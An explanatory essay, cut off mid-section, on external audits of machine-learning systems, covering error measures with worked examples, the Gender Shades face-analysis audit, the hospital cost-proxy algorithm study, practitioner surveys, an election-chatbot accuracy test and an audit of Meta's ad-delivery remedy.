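# What external audits of machine-learning systems find, and how far the results carry

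## What an external audit measures

In an external audit, people independent of the company that built a machine-learning system test it to answer a stated question. The question may be narrow, such as how often face-recognition software matches the wrong face, or wide, such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Academics, journalists, civil-society groups and regulators have carried out these audits, often on products already in use. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, and lists lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls among the results.

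### Models, scores and the people around them

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning a description of a case into a prediction. A computer derives the rule from past examples, called the training set. Each example pairs inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the pixels of a photograph, with a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. Developers often use a proxy label, which stands in for the outcome they want to predict. For example, a developer interested in illness may train on the cost of each patient's care because the hospital's records include cost but not how ill the patient was.

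The trained model gives each new case a score, usually between 0 and 1. In medicine, the score is normally an estimated probability of disease. In face recognition, it measures how similar two images are. To turn scores into decisions, someone chooses a threshold, and the system flags the patient or declares a match when the score is above it.

To find out how good the scores are, the developer needs a test set of further cases with known outcomes, kept out of training. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, calls for a test set that shares no people with the training data and represents the population in which the model will be used. The separation matters because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction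 models (part 1)* with the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They predicted death within 28 days from 14 inputs, ten of which were pure noise, and tested each model on the same patients used to train it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model built from all the records reached 0.815, while models built from small samples appeared to reach anything from 0.7 to just under 1.

The developer builds the model, the deployer (a hospital, a police force, an employer) uses it on people, and the auditor (a person or group) tests the system. One company can be both developer and deployer. The people whose cases the model scores are often not the customers. For example, a firm that sells policing software naturally attends to the officers who use it, but the residents they police may want something different.

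### Four kinds of test

In the most routine test, the developer runs the model on a test set and reports the result. Medical statisticians call this internal validation when the test cases come from the same population as the training cases.

An internal audit is broader than an external one. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people who worked at Google, proposes that a dedicated team of employees examine a product before launch against the company's declared standards, including its ethical principles. Such a team can see training data and intermediate models, which companies often guard as trade secrets, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. Ordinary engineering checks do not replace this audit, because a system can work reliably and still do harm, just as a power plant can produce electricity reliably and still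 pollute. But internal audits lack credibility with outsiders, who do not regard them as independent and rarely get to see the results, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

External auditors usually arrive after launch, when the system has already affected people, and according to Raji and colleagues (2020), they see only the model's outputs. Some auditors get more access. In the summer of 2020, a team at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a startup that screens job candidates for employers. *Algorithm Audits*, by Wilson, reports that the company gave the team source code, documentation and representative data, and paid the university. The contract reserved the team's right to publish, and pymetrics did not learn in advance which tests the team would run. The audit mainly examined whether the code carried out the fairness check as advertised, so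 a favourable result would not show whether the tool picks good employees.

Writers disagree about whether work on those terms counts as external. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues reserve the word for testers with no direct employment or contractual tie to the company, though they acknowledge that some people would call a hired consultant a "third party". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes contractors separately, as second parties. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would look for ways of paying them that reduce their dependence on the company. A reader learns less from the label than from knowing who commissioned the test, who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication.

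Safety-critical industries define an audit more strictly. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, list three conditions from aerospace certification: independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the level at which the fault would occur, so a claim about a whole system requires a test of the whole system. They observe that much of what is called AI auditing lacks this independence. They reviewed 58 documents on auditing more than the model alone, and nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

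Medicine also uses a test called external validation, in which "external" describes the data, not the tester. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines it as applying a model exactly as its developer specified it, without refitting, to a dataset that was not used to develop it, and comparing the predictions with what happened. The new patients may come from the same hospital at a later date or from a different place. The definition allows developers to test their own model this way, so an external validation need not be an external audit. The vocabulary is known to cause confusion, since "validation data" in machine learning can also mean the data a developer uses to tune a model before testing it.

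### From matched applicants to algorithms

External audits take their name and part of their method from field experiments on discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace these experiments to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups had no civil-rights statutes to invoke and worked with researchers to document discrimination, hoping to persuade. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers of different races went through the process of seeking a home. Researchers otherwise matched the testers as closely as they could, so that a difference in treatment would point to race.

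Live testers never match perfectly, and they know what the study is for. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan 2004) avoided both problems by using fictitious résumés instead. The researchers sent nearly 5,000 of them, typically four per advertisement, in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with distinctively white names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, against 6.45% for distinctively African American names. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so they could attribute the gap to the names. The measure is still crude, because it counts callbacks rather than job offers and some employers may not have noticed the name or inferred race from it.

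Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using this method to audit internet platforms, with computer programs or recruited users in place of the testers. They also noted that the housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across a market, so no single landlord mattered much. An audit of an algorithm usually concerns one company's product, and that company can organise against the auditor.

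The word "audit" has since come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, as Vecchione and colleagues complain. This includes studies that compare error rates between groups, such as the well-known Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software. In the résumé experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the name and recorded the response, so they did not need to know which applicants would have made good employees. An auditor who counts errors needs the right answer for every case, such as who is in the photograph or which patients had the disease. If only proxy labels are available, the auditor is counting disagreements with the proxy.

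### Error measures from one table

Suppose a hospital model scores 1,000 patients for a disease, and doctors later find out who had it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only three different scores.

| Score | Patients | Had the disease | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of patients who truly have the disease: 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

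If the hospital sets the threshold at 0.15, the system flags the 200 patients in the second and third rows, of whom 60 are ill and 140 are not. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the system flags (140 of 900, or 15.6%). The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom it misses (40 of 100, or 40%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill (60 of 200, or 30%).

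The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who are flagged, but readers often mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the false positive rate is 15.6%, while 70% of the flags are wrong, because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones. Positive predictive value therefore depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill and both error rates stayed the same, the hospital would get 6 correct flags and 154 false ones, a positive predictive value of just under 4%.

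Raising the threshold to 0.50 reduces false positives but misses more ill patients. The system then flags only 50 patients, 30 of them correctly. The false positive rate drops to 2.2% and positive predictive value doubles to 60%, but the false negative rate rises to 70%. Because total errors fall from 180 to 90, the hospital could truthfully report that accuracy had risen from 82% to 91%, even though the system missed 30 more ill patients and a model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

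AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The table yields 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Each ill patient who scored 0.60 outranks 880 healthy patients and ties with 20, which makes 890 wins; each who scored 0.20 gets 820, and each who scored 0.05 gets 380. The sum is

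(30 × 890 + 30 × 820 + 40 × 380) / 90,000 = 66,500 / 90,000 ≈ 0.74.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely the scores match actual rates of illness. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to be ill. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 800 patients it scored at 5% were ill, as were 30 of the 150 scored at 20% and 30 of the 50 scored at 60%. Halving every score would preserve their order and leave AUROC at 0.74. But a hospital that kept its threshold at 0.15 would then flag 50 patients instead of 200, and would miss 70 ill patients instead of 40.

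*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment, and notes that researchers report calibration less often than measures of ranking. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated for some of them. Riley and colleagues took a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, and applied it to 38,642 others from the same dataset. It ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But its estimates were too high for patients whose predicted risk exceeded 20%, which neither figure would have revealed.

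### One overall figure, two groups

Calculating any of these measures over everyone at once can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and is wrong about 2% of A and 20% of B. It makes 18 errors in A and 20 in B. The overall error rate is only 3.8%, even though a member of group B is ten times as likely as a member of group A to get a wrong answer, and more than half of the errors fall on a tenth of the people.

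Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of the 900 people in group A and 20% of the 100 people in group B. Its overall error rate is 3.8%, an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%), so it mostly describes group A. With 500 people in each group, the same two error rates would give 11%. Disaggregated evaluation reports the rate for each group separately, and a disparity is the difference between those rates, here 18 percentage points. The auditor must also specify which errors the rate counts. In a disease screen, the 20 errors in group B might be ill people sent home or healthy people called back for tests, which are different harms.

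An audit result describes a particular version of a model, tested at a particular confidence threshold, on a particular group of people, under a particular procedure. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the threshold at 80%, while the company recommended 99% for public-safety work. The ACLU answered that 80% was the default. Vecchione and colleagues, who recount the dispute, add that police departments have run searches with composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes, which a test on ordinary portraits does not cover. Developers also keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks.

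## Why developers' own tests miss failures

Developers test their systems before selling them, often with more data than an outsider could collect, and still miss large failures. Sometimes the test set has the same gaps as the training set, so it includes few of the people on whom the system fails. Even when those people are included, a single average sometimes hides the failures. A developer may also have measured the system against the wrong outcome, which a larger test would not correct. Some teams never check a particular group because nobody thought of it or had much reason to test it.

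The clearest cases are a 2017 audit of face-analysis software and a 2019 study of a hospital algorithm. Evidence about development teams comes mostly from interviews and a survey.

### Test sets that share the gaps

Developers usually make the training and test sets by randomly splitting one collection of examples. Both sets then have roughly the same mix of people, so the test reveals little about how the model performs on people who were scarce in the collection. If one face in fifty belongs to a dark-skinned woman, the model has few such faces to learn from and is tested on few of them.

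The way face datasets are collected can make this worse. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, point out that researchers built most large face datasets by running a face-detection program over a mass of photographs. Any face the program missed never entered the dataset, and people who later used the dataset as a test had no sign of the omission. One such dataset, LFW, consists of celebrity photographs and was for years the standard test for face recognition. By one estimate, it was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The developers of one system reported 97.35% accuracy on it, with no breakdown by race or gender.

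Buolamwini found the problem by accident while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. The commercial face-tracking program was so unreliable on darker skin that a lighter-skinned member of the team had to give the public demonstration. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to other commercial programs, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Several didn't detect a face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

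One person's face proves little, so Buolamwini and Gebru examined the contents of two existing benchmarks, the shared test sets that developers use to compare their systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released IJB-A in 2015 as a deliberately diverse set, with faces from many parts of the world, and its makers had avoided using a face detector to select the pictures. Adience, from 2014, was a benchmark for classifying gender and age. One author labelled each person's skin type from a photograph. About 80% of the people in IJB-A and 86% of those in Adience had lighter skin. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

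Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. To get similar numbers of women and men with lighter and darker skin, they used the websites of national parliaments, which publish portraits of named people under licences that allow reuse. They used a ranking of parliaments by share of women to choose three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) and the three highest-ranked African ones (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa).

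| Benchmark | People labelled | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

"Gender Shades" labelled skin type instead of race because people called Black in the United States vary widely in skin colour, and because racial categories differ between countries. The labels follow the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatological surgeon supplied the definitive skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is rough, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, but splitting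 it in the middle reduces the effect of labelling a portrait one type too high or too low. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only two gender categories because the products on sale returned only two.

### Errors that an average hides

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three commercial products that classify a face as male or female: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. Other firms could build these services into their own applications. In their documentation, none of the companies gave accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks or mentioned the training data. Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford, but by publication she had joined the research arm of Microsoft, one of the companies audited.

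The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The products were right about nine times in ten overall, but a buyer who saw only that figure, in the last column, would not know that most of the errors involved darker-skinned women. These women were about a fifth of the people tested and accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors. MIT Media Lab reports that two of the products were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time for women with the darkest of the six skin types, which is about as often as a coin toss would be.

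Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time would also have been misleading. Splitting them by both skin color and gender shows that Face++ failed mainly on women, and far more often on those with darker skin. Of the four groups, darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate. Splitting by skin color alone would have shown only that Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people, which looks like a general difficulty with dark skin.

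The older benchmarks would have made the same products look much better. With the mix of people in IJB-A, IBM's four error rates average out to

(0.044 × 34.7%) + (0.160 × 12.0%) + (0.202 × 7.1%) + (0.594 × 0.3%) ≈ 5.1%

instead of 12.1%. This is only a rough calculation, because it assumes that the product would do equally well on IJB-A's less formal photographs. But it shows how both problems work together. Darker-skinned women would add 1.5 percentage points to the total, and a developer who was content with 95% accuracy would have no reason to look further.

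Picture quality might instead have explained the errors, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable resolution and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody in the other three groups. IBM's product misclassified 33.1% of the same women and Face++'s misclassified 36.0%, which were also the highest error rates of the four groups. Only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin, so Microsoft's zero error rates for lighter-skinned people are less certain, but the figures for darker-skinned women are based on about 150 people.

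Poor photographs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but this does not establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. They also expected higher error rates on everyday photographs than on official portraits, which have cooperative sitters and steady lighting. They tested only gender classification, and left for later work the question of whether face recognition, which matches one face against others, had similar gaps.

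Buolamwini sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published their replies on MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page. IBM said it had been working for nine months on a new version with different training data, and Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Megvii had not replied by 6 February 2018. In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had reduced error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times, after changes that included new training data and a revised internal benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru never saw the companies' own test sets, so it is an inference that these had the same gaps as the public ones. The best evidence for it is that Microsoft changed its benchmark as well as its training data.

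The error rates in the table are out of date. A re-test in August 2018 found smaller gaps in all three products. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* records that IBM has since stopped making face-recognition and face-analysis software, and that Microsoft announced that it was retiring gender classification from its face service.

### A test against the wrong target

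A more balanced test set and a separate error rate for each group were enough to expose the failures of the face products. Neither would have exposed what Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) about a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and more appointments. The *Star Tribune* article *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the program as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

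The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. This prediction was the patient's risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment in care management, and asked the doctors of those who scored above the 55th to consider it. Cost was a proxy label for illness. This seemed defensible because sicker people cost more on average, insurers record cost precisely, and care management exists partly to save money.

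Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the program's inputs and the patients' later costs. They also had the hospital's health records, including diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

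When they compared costs instead, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was a well-calibrated predictor of cost for both groups.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, to lower trust in the health system, and to the way doctors treat Black patients.

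A made-up example shows why more testing against cost could not have revealed the problem. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. A perfect cost model then predicts $12,000 for both a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, and both predictions are exactly right. The developer could test the model on ten million patients, balance them by race and report the error for each group separately. Every error would still be zero, because the test compares predictions with cost and does not measure illness. Improving the cost model would not help either, because an accurate prediction of cost has to include the difference in spending.

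Obermeyer and colleagues then showed that testing against cost can lead a developer to prefer the wrong model. They trained three models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
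|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared the models on cost would choose the first, which performs worst at finding illness and selects the fewest Black patients.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, the study's best-known result. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but a hospital should not expect the same change from a new model, because the simulation used each patient's recorded illness, which a model has to predict. Retraining on chronic conditions brought the share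 to 26.7%. Doctors had not made up the difference with their own judgement either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

The research team took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until the analysis was complete. A grant from the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation paid for the work. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The team and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a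 later version of the product, in an unpaid collaboration, so the 84% comes from a test on past data and doesn't show that anyone's care changed.

The manufacturer evidently had the data to find the failure itself, but it was the outside researchers who compared the score with illness, which was what hospitals wanted to know about. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was accurate but not a full defence, because hospitals were using the program to decide who needed extra care, not to forecast their bills. New York's insurance and health regulators asked the company to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it.

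An outsider who adopts the developer's target will tend to reach the developer's conclusion. The Society of Actuaries, for example, had already compared ten widely used programs, including this one, but measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for illness, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the true gap in illness was larger than 26.3%. The laboratory results provide a partial check on this undercount, but only for patients who had the tests.

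Obermeyer and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the recorded outcome depends on how institutions treat people. Policing software learns from recorded crime, which reflects where the police look, and hiring software may learn from supervisors' ratings, which can be prejudiced.

### Teams that do not know where to look

A team could avoid all of these mistakes and still miss a failure in a group it never thought to examine. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports how people in the industry looked for such failures, based on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and a survey of a wider group of 267 practitioners. Holstein began the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, where the four co-authors worked. One of them, Hanna Wallach, had advised the Microsoft team that repaired the face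 product.

Many interviewees worried about blind spots. One technical director said that people think first of ethnicity and gender, but that for essay-grading software the division between native and non-native speakers might matter more. Nobody had a general list to work from. Some teams met to imagine what could go wrong, but they could only anticipate problems that someone in the room knew enough to think of. A developer of image-captioning software recalled complaints that the product kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries. The team could not easily fix this by adding photographs, because nobody on it knew what the celebrities looked like.

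Many teams relied on their customers to find failures. One engineer said that a team would learn of a fairness problem "if someone raises hell online". Just over half of the survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release, despite having run user studies. A researcher who worked on chatbots described recruiting eight or ten participants at a time for such studies, which is too few to include anyone from many groups.

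Even a team that knows which groups to check may lack the data. Calculating separate error rates for Black and white students requires a record of each student's race, which American companies that sell software to schools are often not allowed to collect. Some teams tried using the demographics of a whole school or region instead, but gave up for lack of time. One interviewee explained that this method is unreliable because sometimes only a school's gifted or remedial students use the product, and their demographics can differ from the school's. A data scientist in automated hiring said their team decided against a tool that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, because its errors could have introduced another bias. Outside auditors may find it easier to get the data they need. Buolamwini and Gebru could collect and label photographs of public figures, and Obermeyer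 and colleagues had a hospital's records of patients' self-reported race.

Developers may also have little motive to look for fairness failures. Only 21% of the survey respondents said that their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% chose "not at all". Interviewees often did fairness work in their own time and mostly without reward from their employers. Several said that their companies searched for security flaws in advance but waited for complaints about fairness. Few teams had numerical measures of fairness or automated tests for it, and without a figure it was hard to persuade colleagues that a problem existed.

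These findings probably describe teams that do better than most of the industry. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had already received bad press, so they may have reached people with an unusual interest in the subject. Companies with more to hide had good reason to decline, and many contacts did, for fear that their employer's name would leak. The survey percentages also have different denominators, because respondents saw some questions only if their earlier answers made them relevant.

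The survey is now seven years old. More recent evidence on company practice is less direct, but it does not suggest the problem has gone away. A 2025 review by Verma and colleagues describes developers who move quickly between several projects and regard documentation of training and test data as time-consuming and optional. Data bought from outside suppliers may arrive with poor labels that nobody has checked. Such a team cannot easily tell who is missing from its test set. The review draws on earlier studies and includes no new survey, so it cannot show how common these habits are today. Incentives have changed somewhat in Europe, where the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for data governance and technical documentation in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medicine.

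### Failures that developers find first

Developers do find problems of this kind, but outsiders seldom hear about them, so it would be unfair to conclude that developers' tests usually fail. Holstein and colleagues asked survey respondents whether their teams had ever found a potential fairness issue in their own products. Of those asked, 49% said yes. Of the rest, 80% suspected that there might be issues they had not yet detected.

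One of the interviewed teams designed a test set to check its image-captioning software for possible biases, and found that the software often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to an imbalance in its training data and replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". Amazon trained an experimental model on its own past hiring data to score job applications, and found that the model marked women down. IBM may be another case. By its own account it was already working on a new face-analysis model, and its chief architect for Watson told MIT Media Lab that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. Outsiders cannot check whether IBM had noticed the gap before Buolamwini wrote.

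Published audits are therefore a selected sample of failures. If developers caught and repaired 90 of every 100 serious disparities before launch, and auditors exposed five of the remaining ten, the public record would contain the five failures of in-house testing but none of the 90 successes. The record would look the same if there had been only ten disparities, developers had caught none, and auditors had found five. The audits in this section show that large disparities can survive a major company's testing and reach the market, but not how often this happens. The survey cannot show that either, because it recorded only whether a team had found any issue, not how many it had found or missed.

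Outside auditors are also limited to systems they can access. Buolamwini and Gebru chose products with public demonstrations, and they left out Google because it offered no public gender classifier at the time. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital that held both the scores and the patients' records. Systems that a company uses only internally, or sells under contracts that keep the scores private, are harder to examine, so the absence of a published failure is weak evidence that they work.

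Auditors have blind spots too, for much the same reasons as developers. Obermeyer and colleagues focused on Black and white patients, and their main comparison left out patients who identified as Hispanic or Asian. They acknowledge that their categories did not let them study patients with more than one racial or ethnic identity. Buolamwini and Gebru had to assign everyone to one of two genders, so their audit has no error rate for transgender people as a group. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was far more balanced by skin type and gender than the sets it replaced, but it covered parliaments from only six countries in Africa and northern Europe, with none from Asia or the Americas.

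## What auditors can see and what each kind of access reveals

Some auditors type questions into a product like any other customer, while others read a company's code or study years of an organisation's records. More access generally lets an auditor answer harder questions, but it usually requires permission, and whoever gives permission can attach conditions.

### Questions from outside

An auditor who queries a system from outside sends it inputs, records the outputs and compares them with the right answers. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, tested six AI models this way on questions American voters might ask (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, on matters such as registration and voting by mail, and five leading questions built on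 false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. To grade the answers to the ordinary questions, they compiled full answers from official sources. A language model then looked for possible errors, and seven analysts made the final judgements.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but omitted something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November, a day late. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best English score (89%) and Muse Spark the worst (61%). On the leading questions, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

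Each English score is based on 150 questions, each asked once, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. The researchers therefore treat differences between models as only indicative. They also chose states where election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be in a national sample.

It is harder to know whether voters would have seen these answers at all. For five of the six models, the researchers used the API, the interface through which programmers' own software sends questions to a model. The public chatbot may add hidden instructions, filters and election safeguards, and may draw on the user's earlier conversations. Companies have used this difference to dispute unwelcome results. After an earlier test of five chatbots on election questions, Meta told CBS News that the testers had used Llama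 2, a model for developers. Meta said it had put the same questions to its public product, Meta AI, and that most of the answers directed users to information from election authorities. The objection was fair, but the evidence for the better result came from Meta's own re-test.

Meta offered no comparable developer interface in 2026, so de la Fuente and colleagues typed their questions into its public chatbot by hand. The chatbot came last of the six, so testing the public product evidently does not guarantee a high score. The researchers acknowledge that Meta's result is not directly comparable with the other five because the procedure was different.

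Research on how much a model's behaviour differs between the developer interface and the chatbot is recent. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. For health questions, *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes the difference as largely untested, though there are good reasons to expect one. ChatGPT's health feature includes health-specific training and can use medical records that a person connects, neither of which a tester can reproduce through the developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recommends testing both interfaces so that auditors do not mistake one's behaviour for the other's.

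Testing the public product by copying answers by hand is slow, and the product can change before the work is finished. Around 2 February 2026, during the test described in States United's *AI and Elections*, Google AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, and it seemed to do so more often for election questions. The answers collected in January were then in a format that many users no longer saw.

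Outside testers can count a model's wrong answers through any interface, but they cannot see why the model gave them. They also do not know how many voters asked these questions, or whether anyone missed a deadline because of a wrong answer.

### Paired experiments on a live platform

An advertising platform chooses who sees an advertisement, and that choice has no single right answer to check. The auditor can instead run an advertisement twice, changing one thing the second time, and compare the audiences. The résumé experiment used the same logic, changing only the name.

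*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test a remedy for discrimination. Even when an advertiser chooses a neutral audience, Meta's software may show an advertisement mostly to one group, partly because it predicts who will click. In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements. Under the settlement, it introduced the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the advertiser's bids while an advertisement runs so that the audience is closer to the mix of people who were eligible to see it.

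The settlement measures the remaining gap, called variance, by adding up the differences between the two mixes and halving the total. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of an advertisement's views and women 60%, the variance is

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.10, or 10%.

An advertiser switches the system on by declaring that an advertisement is for housing. Real housing advertisements must carry that label, so the researchers used advertisements for other things (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services) and labelled one copy of each pair as housing. They tested each of the six advertisements three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20, so the main experiment cost at most $1,440. The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's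 voter records, which list race and gender, and included equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Because Meta does not report the race of the people who see an advertisement, they arranged the audiences so that a viewer's location would indicate race.

Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system on, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system. But advertisements under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. With a fixed budget, these two figures measure nearly the same effect. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Equality improved partly because the better-served group lost views that the other group did not gain.

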